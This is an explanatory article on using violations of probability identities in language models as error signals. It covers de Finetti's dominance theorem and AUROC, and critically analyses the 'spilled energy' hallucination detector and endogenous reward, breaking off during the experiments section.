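# Violations of mathematical self-consistency in language models as signals of error

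## The identities, and why breaking one can reveal an error

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by computing probabilities. People also ask them for probabilities directly. Probabilities have to satisfy certain equations, and a model's probabilities sometimes do not. If a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and a 50% chance of not passing, at least one figure is wrong, because the two should add up to 100%. This is clear even before the vote. Researchers have therefore proposed using such violations as a warning sign of error, since a program can measure them without knowing the right answer.

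A set of probability judgments is *incoherent* if it breaks at least one rule of probability. An *identity* is an equation that a coherent set must satisfy. The *residual* is the measured gap between two quantities that an identity makes equal. In the bill example, the residual is 0.2, the amount by which the two figures together exceed 1.

### From tokens to probabilities

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's primary training objective as next-token prediction, which means predicting each token from the ones before it. At each step the network computes a logit, a raw score that can be any real number, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each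 result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, Paris, Lyon and Nice, and that after "The capital of France is" their logits were 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The natural logarithm of that sum, 2.41, is the log-sum-exp, a single number that summarises all the logits at one step. Adding 100 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the probabilities stay the same while the log-sum-exp rises to 102.41. The probabilities therefore determine the differences between logits but not their overall level.

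To write text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats these steps until it picks a special end token.

### Four identities

Normalisation requires that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes covering every case sum to 1. The probabilities of the three city names above satisfy this: 0.665 + 0.245 + 0.090 = 1. For a single event A, it means that P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

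By the chain rule, a joint probability equals a product of conditional probabilities. In an example from the lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a model assigns a probability of 0.04 to "The" as the first word, 0.13 to "best" after "The", and 0.22 to stopping after "The best". The complete text "The best" then has probability 0.04 × 0.13 × 0.22 = 0.001144.

By the law of total probability, the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities under each possible state, weighted by the probability of that state. One problem given to language models in *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) concerns an invented textile plant that may close by the end of the year. A newspaper has reported that the plant will stay open. On the evidence in the problem, the newspaper is a careful source with probability 0.258 and a careless one with probability 0.742. The chance of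 closure is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Bayes' rule uses the same numbers to calculate the probability of the state given the event: P(state given event) = P(state) × P(event given state) / P(event). If the plant closes, the probability that the newspaper was careful falls from 0.258 to 0.258 × 0.114 / 0.307, or about 0.096. The drop makes sense because the newspaper's report turned out to be wrong.

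### Where a violation can appear

A model that reads from left to right satisfies normalisation at every step because softmax divides by the total. It also satisfies the chain rule, because the probability of a text is defined as the product of the step probabilities. Multiplying them again as a test would give the same number, apart from rounding.

The probabilities of all finite texts can sum to less than 1 even when the probabilities at each step sum to 1. In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) describe a toy model that writes only the letters a and b. As long as it has written only a's, it adds another a with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.1, and otherwise switches to b, after which it never stops. The probabilities of all its finite texts sum to 0.1 / (1 − 0.7), which is one third. The other two thirds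 of the probability goes to texts that never end. Du and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with Transformers, the network design behind most large language models, so both identities hold for their whole texts as well.

A residual can therefore appear only when someone obtains the same quantity in two ways, most easily by asking the model two questions. For example, the model gives the token Yes one probability after "Will the bill pass?" and another after "Will the bill fail to pass?" Softmax makes the token probabilities sum to 1 within each prompt, but it doesn't make the two Yes probabilities sum to 1, so they can easily add up to 1.2.

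A model can therefore be coherent in one sense and incoherent in another. Suppose a model had learned the distribution of human writing perfectly. If the people who wrote its training text overestimated the chance of whichever outcome they were asked about, passing or failing, the model would too. Its probabilities for *texts* would obey every rule, but its answers, taken as judgments about the *bill*, would not. This is plausible, since Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's judgments about logically related events deviate systematically from the identities, in a pattern that resembles the human one. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) accordingly treats coherence in its tests as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to "true" beliefs.

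Changing the order of the computation also gives two routes to the same probability. Bidirectional transformers learn to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides of it, so a sentence's probability can be computed by adding its words in any order, but the result can depend on the order. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) therefore averages each sentence's log-probability over 100 random orders. The left-to-right models in the same study needed only a single sum of log-probabilities. *CONTESTS* (2024) tests for this inconsistency by comparing different routes to the joint probability of two tokens.

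### Three kinds of identity

What a residual proves depends on why the two quantities ought to be equal.

Some identities hold for any coherent set of answers, whatever the facts are. Examples are P(A) + P(not A) = 1 and, when the model supplies every term, the law of total probability and Bayes' rule. Violating one of these identities proves that the answers are incoherent. Missing information doesn't excuse the violation, because someone who knows nothing about A can still give probabilities for A and not A that sum to 1. A single bidirectional network is also incoherent if it gives a sentence different probabilities depending on the order in which its tokens are predicted, provided that all of its conditional probabilities are read as describing one joint distribution.

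Other identities hold only for an ideal model of the data. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the chain rule to show that a true distribution gives a text the same probability whether one predicts its tokens forwards, backwards or in any other fixed order. A network trained on ordinary text and another trained on the same text reversed would therefore give each text the same probability if both had learned the true distribution. Real networks only approximate it, so the two can disagree even if each is coherent on its own. Their disagreement shows that at least one of them has the distribution wrong.

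Other equations hold only under an added interpretation of the logits. Physicists and some machine-learning researchers work with energies, which are unnormalised negative log-probabilities, so lower energy means more likely. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) describes how to interpret an ordinary classifier this way. The negative of a logit becomes the energy of an input together with a label, and the negative log-sum-exp becomes the energy of the input alone. The paper then computes that second quantity at every token of a language model's output. But as the example with the added 100 showed, the level of the logits can shift without changing the probabilities, so no rule of probability can fix that level. A proposed error signal called spilled energy is based on an equation between a logit at one step and the log-sum-exp at the next. That equation therefore needs a premise from outside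 probability theory. Its residual may still correlate with mistakes, but this has to be tested by experiment. The two arguments that follow apply to it only if the extra premise is true.

### Disagreement as a lower bound on error

The more elementary argument is the triangle inequality. Let t be the true value of some quantity, and let a and b be two estimates of it. The distance from a to b cannot be longer than the detour through t:

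|a − b| ≤ |a − t| + |b − t|

If two estimates of the same probability differ by r, their errors sum to at least r, and the larger error is at least r/2. The two answers about the bill give two estimates of P(A), 0.7 directly and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 from the opposite event, which differ by 0.2. If the true probability is 0.6, each estimate is off by 0.1, and the errors sum to exactly 0.2. If it is 0.9, the errors are 0.2 and 0.4, which sum to 0.6. In general, the errors sum to exactly r when the true probability lies between the estimates, and to more than r when both estimates are too high or both are too low.

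The argument works on any scale that measures distance. Potash applies it to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%, and the answers 0.7 and 0.5 are 0.85 apart.

Inequalities can reveal errors in a similar way. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that assigns Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. To be consistent, the model must also assign Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team cannot win the tournament without doing so. If it assigns a lower chance, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. Fluri and colleagues add that one cannot know in advance which.

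The size of the residual can't show which of the two estimates, a or b, is worse, because swapping them leaves it unchanged. Knowing which is usually worse in one model doesn't settle the question for another model either. Potash found that in some models it was usually the direct answer, while in others it was the figure calculated from the model's own component probabilities. A residual of zero also doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. If both are 0.7 and the true chance is 0.1, they agree perfectly but are both badly wrong.

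How informative the bound is also depends on what counts as the truth, t. It is informative when t is a probability that someone could in principle work out, as in the textile-plant problem. If t is the outcome itself, 1 or 0, the bound still holds but tells us little. When the bill passes, the estimates 0.7 and 0.5 miss the outcome by 0.3 and 0.5, a total of 0.8. Two estimates of 0.6 have no residual, but they miss it by 0.4 each, which also totals 0.8.

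### De Finetti's dominance theorem

Squared error does differ between those two cases, and a stronger argument rests on it. The argument goes back to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, whose 1974 book set out two ways a set of probabilities can be defective, as *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) recounts.

One argument involves betting. Treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs. A forecaster who gives A a probability of 0.7 and not-A a probability of 0.5 should be willing to buy a ticket on each at those prices. The two tickets cost 1.2 together and exactly one of them pays, so the forecaster loses 0.2 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

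The other defect concerns accuracy, measured by the Brier score. This score is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A set of forecasts has the defect if another set would get a lower score whatever happens. De Finetti proved that a set of forecasts has this defect exactly when it has the first.

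For the bill, the rival is 0.6 and 0.4:

| Forecast for A and not-A | Penalty if A happens | Penalty if A does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| Gain | 0.02 | 0.02 |

We can see why this always works by plotting the forecast for A on one axis and the forecast for not-A on the other. The possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts are the points on the straight line between them. The forecast (0.7, 0.5) lies off that line, and the nearest point on it, its *projection*, is (0.6, 0.4). By Pythagoras' theorem, moving to the projection reduces the squared distance to each outcome by the square of the distance moved, here 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

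Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove the general result in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. With more events, the line becomes a many-sided solid whose corners are the logically possible combinations of outcomes. The guaranteed gain is at least the distance, in the scoring rule's own measure, from the forecast to its projection onto the solid. They show that every incoherent forecast has a coherent rival with a lower penalty in every possible case, and that a coherent forecast has no rival that does at least as well in every case.

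The theorem covers squared error and every other continuous scoring rule that is strictly proper, which means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by reporting what they believe. Predd and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who believes 0.6. Under squared error, the expected penalty is 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. Under absolute error, the penalties are 0.48 and 0.47, so exaggerating lowers the expected penalty and the rule is not proper. The theorem fails for absolute error, because 0.6 and 0.4 only tie with 0.7 and 0.5, and no other coherent pair does better in both cases. The choice among proper rules affects which coherent pair improves on 0.7 and 0.5 by the same amount in both cases. With the logarithmic score, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, that pair is about 0.604 and 0.396.

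Philosophers took up the theorem as an argument about rational belief. James Joyce gave the original version of the argument in 1998, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*. He argued that anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability could have had others that were more accurate in every possible world. The encyclopedia's main article, *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), reports Ben Levinstein's objection that how much a question matters can depend on how the world turns out. If the weights in the score vary this way, the argument fails.

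For error detection, the more pressing problem is that the theorem guarantees only a small reduction in error, and most of a forecaster's error can be undetectable by any identity. For an event and its opposite, the guaranteed reduction in squared error is half the square of the residual. A residual of 0.2 guarantees a reduction of 0.02, out of a total of 0.34 or 0.74 depending on whether the event happens, and a residual of 0.1 guarantees only 0.005.

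The guaranteed gain is also in the total error of the two forecasts, not necessarily in the error of each. If the bill passes, moving the forecast from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the squared error on that question from 0.09 to 0.16. The squared error on the other forecast falls by slightly more, so the total falls. A user who asked only whether the bill would pass would then get a less accurate forecast after the repair. The theorem therefore does not contradict *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), which adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent with its answers to related questions and found no improvement in accuracy.

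A coherent forecaster can still be very inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar imagine one who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. No Dutch book exists against that forecaster, and no rival forecast is better in every possible case, because the forecast would be perfect in one conceivable case. Less extreme coherent forecasts can also do badly. If a forecaster gives the bill a 0.9 chance of passing and a 0.1 chance of failing, and it fails, the penalty is 1.62, more than twice that of the incoherent 0.7 and 0.5. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) makes the same point about testing. De Finetti's condition is both necessary and sufficient for coherence, so a model that passes a complete check has passed every possible coherence test on the same answers, but its picture of the world may still be badly wrong.

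### Ranking models and flagging answers

Logically, then, a residual shows only that something is off by at least a certain amount. How well residuals pick out wrong answers in practice has to be measured, usually with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%.

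Say a model has given two wrong answers, with residuals of 0.30 and 0.10, and three right ones, with residuals of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02. The wrong answer has the larger residual in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. (A tie counts as half.) AUROC depends only on the order of the residuals, so researchers can use it to compare detectors that use different units. It does not measure the share of flagged answers that are wrong. If errors are rare, even a detector with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms.

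A separate finding is that more coherent models tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models and found a rank correlation of 0.91 between average incoherence and average Brier score, where 1 means identical rankings. Paleka and colleagues likewise found that several of their consistency measures correlate with accuracy across forecasters. Such results can help someone choose a model when the outcomes are years away, but they do not show that a given model's inconsistent answers are the wrong ones.

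Residuals can rank models by accuracy without showing which of a model's answers are wrong. In an extreme case, model X has a residual of 0.01 on every answer and gets 10% of its answers wrong, while model Y has a residual of 0.2 on every answer and gets 40% wrong. The residuals rank the two models correctly, but within either model they are all tied, so the AUROC is 50%. Pooling equal numbers of answers from both models would still give an AUROC of 70%, purely because a wrong answer is more likely to have come from Y. Evidence that residuals flag individual wrong answers therefore has to come from comparisons within one model.

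Potash made that comparison for seven models. In each, the rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer was between 0.40 and 0.62. Potash acknowledges that some of this correlation follows from arithmetic. By the triangle inequality, if the residual is large, then the direct answer or the figure it is compared with must be far from the truth.

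## Spilled energy: definition and whether it must be zero

Spilled energy is the logit of the token chosen at one step minus the log-sum-exp of the logits at the next step. Calculating it takes only the logits that a model computes while writing one answer, whereas most consistency checks need at least two prompts or two ways of running the same text through a model. Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026) proposed it in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* as a way to detect hallucinations, by which they mean any kind of error in a model's output. They argue that the logit and the log-sum-exp should be equal, and they report that the difference tends to be larger when the answer is wrong. The equality does not follow from probability theory alone, and their derivation also relies on an assumption about the logits.

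### A classifier read as an energy-based model

An energy-based model assigns each possible object an energy E and a probability e^(−E) / Z. The normalising constant Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all possible objects, so the probabilities sum to 1.

*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl et al., 2019) applied this idea to image classifiers. A classifier gives the probability of each label given an image, but not the probability of the image itself. To get that, the paper defines the joint probability of an image and a label as e^(logit) / Z, where Z now sums over all images and all labels. Summing the joint probability over all labels gives the probability of the image. Dividing the joint probability by the image's probability cancels Z and gives the usual softmax, so the classifier's predictions don't change.

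Under this definition, as Grathwohl and colleagues point out, adding a constant to all the logits for one image changes the probability of the image but not the probabilities of its labels. To choose that constant well, they added a second training objective that raised the probability of real images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network classified 92.9% of the images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a conventional network. Developers do not normally train language models on a comparable objective.

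### Two energies for one text

At each step, a language model is a classifier whose input is the text so far and whose label is the next token. Write s for the text so far, x for the next token, and sx for the text with x added. Let f(s, x) be the logit of x after s, and let L(s) be the log-sum-exp of all the logits after s. Softmax then gives

log P(x | s) = f(s, x) − L(s)

Minut and colleagues interpret each step the way Grathwohl and colleagues interpret a classifier. The text s is the input, and the next token x is its label. The input and label together form the text sx, which has energy −f(s, x). The input alone has energy −L(s), which Minut and colleagues call the marginal energy because it comes from summing over every possible next token.

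Unlike an image classifier's label, the token a language model chooses becomes part of the next input. The text sx therefore receives two energies, −f(s, x) when s is the input and x is its label, and −L(sx) one step later, when sx is the input.

The argument that these should agree starts from the chain rule, which allows us to write P(x | s) as P(sx) / P(s). When we multiply such fractions along a text, the numerator P(sx) at one step cancels the denominator P(sx) at the next. Softmax is also a fraction, with e^f(s, x) on top and e^L(s) below. Minut and colleagues match the two fractions part by part. On this matching, both e^f(s, x) and e^L(sx) stand for P(sx), so they should cancel too. The spilled energy is the amount by which they fail to do so, on a logarithmic scale:

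spilled energy of x = f(s, x) − L(sx)

The paper's definition contains a sign error. The energy form equals L(sx) − f(s, x), but the logit form, which an appendix repeats, is the formula above. Minut and colleagues propose spilled energy and marginal energy as separate error signals, and also try multiplying spilled energy by the absolute value of marginal energy.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens. At one step their logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the program chooses the first token. At the next step the logits are 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 64.71, and the logarithm of that sum is 4.17. The spilled energy of the chosen token is 5 − 4.17 = 0.83, and the marginal energy of the text ending with that token is −4.17.

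### Shifting the logits

Adding 10 to every logit in the second set gives 14, 12 and 11. The probabilities stay at 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, but the log-sum-exp rises to 14.17 and the spilled energy falls to −9.17. Adding 0.83 instead of 10 would make the spilled energy zero, and a suitable constant would give any other value. All these versions of the model produce the same texts with the same frequencies, including the same errors, so no rule of probability can require the spilled energy to be zero.

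The spilled energy can even be made zero at every step of every text by replacing each logit f(s, x) with log P(sx), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole text up to and including x. This doesn't change any prediction, because log P(sx) = log P(s) + log P(x | s), so all the logits after s shift by the same amount. The new log-sum-exp after s is log P(s), since the probabilities P(sx) sum to P(s) over all tokens x. Likewise, the log-sum-exp one step later is log P(sx), which equals the new logit of the chosen token.

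In the example, suppose we replace each logit with the log-probability of the whole sequence of tokens from the first of the two steps up to and including that token. The first set of logits becomes −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14, and the second becomes −0.31, −2.31 and −3.31. The log-sum-exp of the second set is then −0.14, which equals the chosen token's logit, so the spilled energy is zero. The same change can be made to any language model without altering its output probabilities. A model that answers that the capital of Italy is Sydney would still give that answer just as often after its spilled energy was removed.

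Another way to fix the level is to subtract the log-sum-exp from each set of logits, which turns them into log-probabilities. Every log-sum-exp is then zero, and the spilled energy is the log-probability of the chosen token, −0.14 in the example. Someone who has only a model's log-probabilities therefore cannot recover the spilled energy of its original logits.

Minut and colleagues acknowledge that neither the network nor its training loss forces the two quantities to agree, but they hold that the goal of language modelling implies that the quantities should. That goal is to give each token of the training text a high probability. Each token gets the same probability from a model as from its twin, so the two models meet the goal equally well.

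### Normalising constants at different steps

In an appendix, Minut and colleagues offer a proof about the normalising constants that might seem to supply the missing premise. At step i, the input is a text of i − 1 tokens. They define one constant for the probability of such a text together with its next token, and another for the probability of the text alone. Both constants equal the same sum, Z_i, which adds up e^(logit) over every text of i − 1 tokens and every possible next token.

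The proof is correct, but both constants belong to step i. Spilled energy compares a logit from step i with a log-sum-exp from step i + 1, where the constant is Z_(i+1). Even if each step's logits gave the right probability for the text sx, the two expressions for it would be

e^f(s, x) / Z_i = e^L(sx) / Z_(i+1)

Taking logarithms gives a spilled energy of log Z_i − log Z_(i+1), which is zero only if the constants at the two steps are equal. The appendix does not show that they are equal.

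They can differ, for example, in a model with a vocabulary of two tokens where every logit is 0, so each token always has probability 1/2. Step 1 has a single input, the empty text, so Z_1 = 1 + 1 = 2. Step 2 has two possible inputs, each with two possible next tokens, so Z_2 = 4. The logit at step 1 gives a one-token text the probability 1/Z_1 = 1/2. The log-sum-exp at step 2 is log 2, which gives the same text the probability 2/Z_2 = 2/4. Both steps give the text the same probability, but the spilled energy is 0 − log 2 ≈ −0.69.

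In another appendix, Minut and colleagues consider a larger version of this case, in which all the logits are divided by a very large number, known as the temperature. All tokens become equally likely, and the spilled energy approaches minus the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which would be about −11.5 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. They describe this as a systematic error that the temperature introduces. But choosing every token with equal probability is coherent, even though the resulting text would be useless.

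If each step's logits represent the probabilities of whole texts, the spilled energy should at least be the same for all texts of the same length, because log Z_i − log Z_(i+1) depends only on the step. Differences in spilled energy between texts would then have some meaning. However, the premise is still an assumption about the logits, since one can shift the logits after one text and leave those after another unchanged.

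### What the quantity contains

The softmax formula allows us to replace f(s, x) with log P(x | s) + L(s). The definition then becomes

spilled energy of x = log P(x | s) + L(s) − L(sx)

So the spilled energy is the log-probability of the chosen token plus the fall in the log-sum-exp from that step to the next. In the example, the log-probability is −0.14 and the log-sum-exp falls from 5.14 to 4.17, which again gives 0.83.

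The two parts can change spilled energy in opposite directions. If a model assigns lower probability to its wrong answers than to its right ones, the log-probability term lowers the spilled energy of the wrong answers. Spilled energy can then be higher on wrong answers only if the log-sum-exp falls further after a wrong token than after a right one, by more than the difference in log-probability.

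When we add up the spilled energy of all the tokens in an answer, each log-sum-exp in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first and last remain:

total spilled energy = log P(answer | prompt) + L(prompt) − L(prompt and answer)

The total is therefore the log-likelihood of the answer plus two boundary terms. One is L(prompt), which is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The other depends on the logits for the possible next tokens after the answer.

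Minut and colleagues describe spilled energy as a deviation that accumulates as the program generates tokens, but a correct calculation of the likelihood can include it. Suppose the program in the example chooses the first token again at the second step, where its logit is 4. The probability of the two tokens together is 0.867 × 0.844 = 0.73. If the intermediate terms cancelled, the logarithm of this probability would be the last logit minus the first log-sum-exp, 4 − 5.14 = −1.14, which corresponds to a probability of 0.32. Adding the spilled energy of 0.83 gives −0.31, which corresponds to the correct probability of 0.73.

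### Nagarajan's objection and explanation

In the blog post *What does a language model model?*, the machine-learning researcher Vaishnavh Nagarajan questions whether the numerators and denominators of the two fractions must match. Equal fractions can have different numerators, as 2/3 and 4/6 do. The softmax fraction equals P(sx) / P(s), but it also equals P(x | s) / 1, where the denominator is the sum of the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Nagarajan had always read it the second way, taking the logit to track how likely the next token is given the text, rather than how likely the whole text is. On that reading, the numerator at one step need not equal the denominator at the next, which is always 1.

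The readings differ in the normalising constant. A tutorial by Dai and Du (2026), *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, explains that the same energy function can define a joint distribution, if one constant covers all inputs and outputs, or a conditional distribution, if each input has its own constant, as in softmax. Dai and Du also give an energy-based description of autoregressive models, which, like language models, generate one variable at a time. In that description, the energy is a sum of terms from conditional probabilities that are already normalised, so it does not depend on the level of the logits.

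Nagarajan suggests that spilled energy still works because training tends to set the level of the logits in an informative way, even though it does not have to. On familiar text, training has pushed the logit of the correct next token far up and the other logits far down, so the log-sum-exp is large. On unfamiliar text, such as text that contains a wrong answer, training has not pushed the logits in any direction, and they may stay small. A token that leads from familiar text into unfamiliar text would then be followed by a low log-sum-exp and have high spilled energy.

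The way training changes the logits gives this idea some support. Dai and Du show that, for a softmax classifier, the gradient for each class is proportional to its predicted probability minus its label, where the label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These differences sum to zero. If training could move the logits freely, each step would therefore raise the correct token's logit by exactly as much as it lowered the others in total, and the average logit would never change. For example, training might move three logits from 0, 0 and 0 to 4, −2 and −2, which keeps their average at 0 but raises their log-sum-exp from 1.10 to about 4. In a real network, all contexts share the same weights, and the usual training algorithms rescale the step for each weight separately, so the balance is only approximate.

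This also suggests a limit to the explanation. If the average logit stays roughly constant, a high log-sum-exp means that the model strongly favours a few next tokens. That can happen because the text is familiar, but ordinary text also has a low log-sum-exp if it could continue in many ways. Minut and colleagues find false alarms on punctuation and on words at the start of sentences, which they attribute to the many plausible continuations.

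Nagarajan likewise notes that logits can be small on a reasonable text because the model has learned it poorly. The post leaves open whether the logits of a model that had learned every conditional probability perfectly would reflect the joint probability, and whether the tendency has a precise mathematical form. The twin construction settles part of this by showing that perfect conditional probabilities are compatible with any level of the logits, so an answer must come from how training works.

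### The soft Bellman reading

In another interpretation of the logits, taken from reinforcement learning, the same difference has a natural meaning and is usually not zero. Reinforcement learning studies how a program should choose actions to collect rewards. For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and a reward is a number attached to that choice. In the maximum-entropy version of the problem, the program also gets a bonus for making its choices more random.

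Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, work out what this means for next-token prediction. They write the logit of a token as its immediate reward r plus the value of the text that results:

f(s, x) = r(s, x) + L(sx)

This is a case of the soft Bellman equation. The log-sum-exp is the value because it acts like a softened maximum: for the logits 4, 2 and 1 it is 4.17, slightly more than the largest. Solving for the reward gives r(s, x) = f(s, x) − L(sx), which is the spilled energy. The token that ends a text has no next step, so its reward is its logit.

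Blondel and colleagues prove that this conversion works in both directions. If we define the energy of each complete response as minus the sum of its rewards, the resulting energy-based model gives every response exactly the same probability as the original language model. Its normalising constant is e^L(prompt).

Suppose a text begins with A or B. After A it can end with a full stop or an exclamation mark, and after B only with a full stop, which makes three complete texts. If all the rewards are zero, the ending tokens have logits of 0, A has a logit of log 2 = 0.69, and B has a logit of 0. A then has a probability of 2/3, and each complete text has a probability of 1/3. If B instead has a reward of log 4 = 1.39, its logit rises to 1.39 and its probability to 2/3. Its spilled energy is also 1.39, which shows only that the model favours texts that begin with B.

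If the reward were zero at every step, including the last, all complete texts would be equally likely, as in the first version of this example. The twin model with no spilled energy avoids this because its ending tokens carry the entire reward. Blondel and colleagues also note that one can always assign all the reward to the last step. Distributing the reward differently over the steps shifts the logits but doesn't change the probabilities of the texts.

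Their result holds for functions that can take any value for any text, but a real network has to approximate these functions. They point out that each logit must then represent both the immediate reward and the value of all possible continuations, and that the network has only the earlier text to work from. Approximation errors could produce odd values of f(s, x) − L(sx), and these might well accompany mistakes. But the reading gives no reason to treat zero as the correct value.

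### Endogenous reward, where a high value is good

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, use the same difference to tell good answers from bad ones. Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, a second network that has learned from human preferences to score answers. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on next-token prediction already contains such a scorer. They call its output the *endogenous reward*:

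endogenous reward of x = f(s, x) − α log Σ e^(f(sx, y) / α)

The sum runs over every possible next token y, and α is a temperature. When α is 1, this is the spilled energy. For other values of α, it is α times the spilled energy that Minut and colleagues define at temperature α.

The derivation uses inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from an expert's behaviour, and treats the training texts as that behaviour. Li and colleagues show that a model's logits solve one version of this problem, because that version reduces to making the training texts as likely as possible. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal training texts among the derivation's assumptions, which overstates the quality of much text from the web.

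The logits are also only one solution among many, since adding the same constant to every logit after a given text leaves the likelihood unchanged. *LC-ERD* (2026), which recovers a reward from logits in the same way, overlooks this in an appendix. It argues that the two problems have the same set of solutions and concludes that the logits are the function that the expert's behaviour reveals, although other functions belong to that set too. Li and colleagues are more careful, stating that even complete knowledge of the expert's behaviour would not determine the true reward, and they make no claim about how close the endogenous reward comes to it.

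In their tests, Li and colleagues treat a higher score as a sign of a better answer. On RM-Bench, where the task is to pick the better of two responses, the endogenous reward of a model with 7 billion parameters was right 70.2% of the time on average. The best of four purpose-trained reward models scored 70.1%, and the best other method that required no training scored 64.6%. They also trained a mathematics model to increase its endogenous reward, and its average score on five sets of problems rose from 33.0 to 38.8. Minut and colleagues, by contrast, treat a high value of the same expression as a sign of error.

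The explanation is that they apply it to different stretches of text. Li and colleagues add up the reward over a whole response, whereas Minut and colleagues look only at the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as the name of a city. Suppose a model could answer a question about the capital of Italy with either Rome or Sydney, followed immediately by the token that ends the text. The logits in this table are invented:

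| | Rome | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the city's name | 10 | 6 |
| Log-sum-exp at the next step | 12 | 5 |
| Spilled energy of the name | −2 | 1 |
| Logit of the ending token | 11.9 | 4.5 |
| Total reward of the response | 9.9 | 5.5 |

Sydney has the higher spilled energy, so a detector applied to the name would correctly rate it as more suspect. A reward model that scores whole responses would correctly score Rome higher, because its total is higher. The high log-sum-exp after Rome counts against the name but is added back in the reward for the ending token.

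A shift in the logits can change the ranking by spilled energy but not the ranking by total. Subtracting 5 from every logit that follows Rome changes no probability, but it raises the spilled energy of Rome from −2 to 3, which makes Rome the more suspect answer. The logit of the ending token falls from 11.9 to 6.9, which offsets this and keeps the total at 9.9. The success of endogenous reward on whole responses is therefore not evidence for or against spilled energy as a detector.

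The total also adds no new information about a response. Li and colleagues show that, apart from the factor α, it equals the response's log-likelihood plus a term that depends only on the prompt. For two responses to the same prompt, choosing the higher reward therefore means choosing the more likely response. They also prove that if the model's log-probabilities are always within ε of the expert's, the model's probability of preferring one response to another differs from the expert's by at most αε/2 times the number of tokens. With α = 1, ε = 0.01 and 200 tokens, the bound is already 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

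High likelihood is also an imperfect sign of quality. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) reports that using each token's log-probability directly as a reward creates a bias towards trivial text, and proposes a correction. Li and colleagues warn of a more serious risk, that a model trained on its own endogenous reward could reinforce false statements because they fit the patterns it has already learned.

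## Spilled energy as an error detector: the experiments

Even if spilled energy has no reason to be zero, it could tend to be higher when an answer is wrong. Minut and colleagues looked for this pattern in two experiments. In the first, models read long sums containing errors that the researchers had inserted. In the second, models answered questions from nine benchmarks, and spilled energy reached average AUROCs of 69% to 77% on six small models. It beat the logit and the trained classifiers in the paper's main tables, but other results in the paper are less favourable.

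### Sums with inserted errors

The sums used 13-digit integers according to the figure captions, but integers of more than 14 digits according to the main text. Minut and colleagues compared correct totals with wrong ones made by adding a random offset. They called offsets of 1,000 to 10,000 easy to detect, 100 to 1,000 medium, and 1 to 10 hard. A hard error usually changes only the last digit or two.

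The paper plots results for Llama-3 8B, its instruction-tuned version, Qwen3 8B and the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. The labels 8B and 7B give the number of parameters in billions. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests, and a model without it is called a base model. In all four models, spilled energy was generally higher for wrong totals than for right ones. It separated the two better than the logit did, especially for the smallest offsets. The paper presents these results only as histograms and curves, without AUROC figures.

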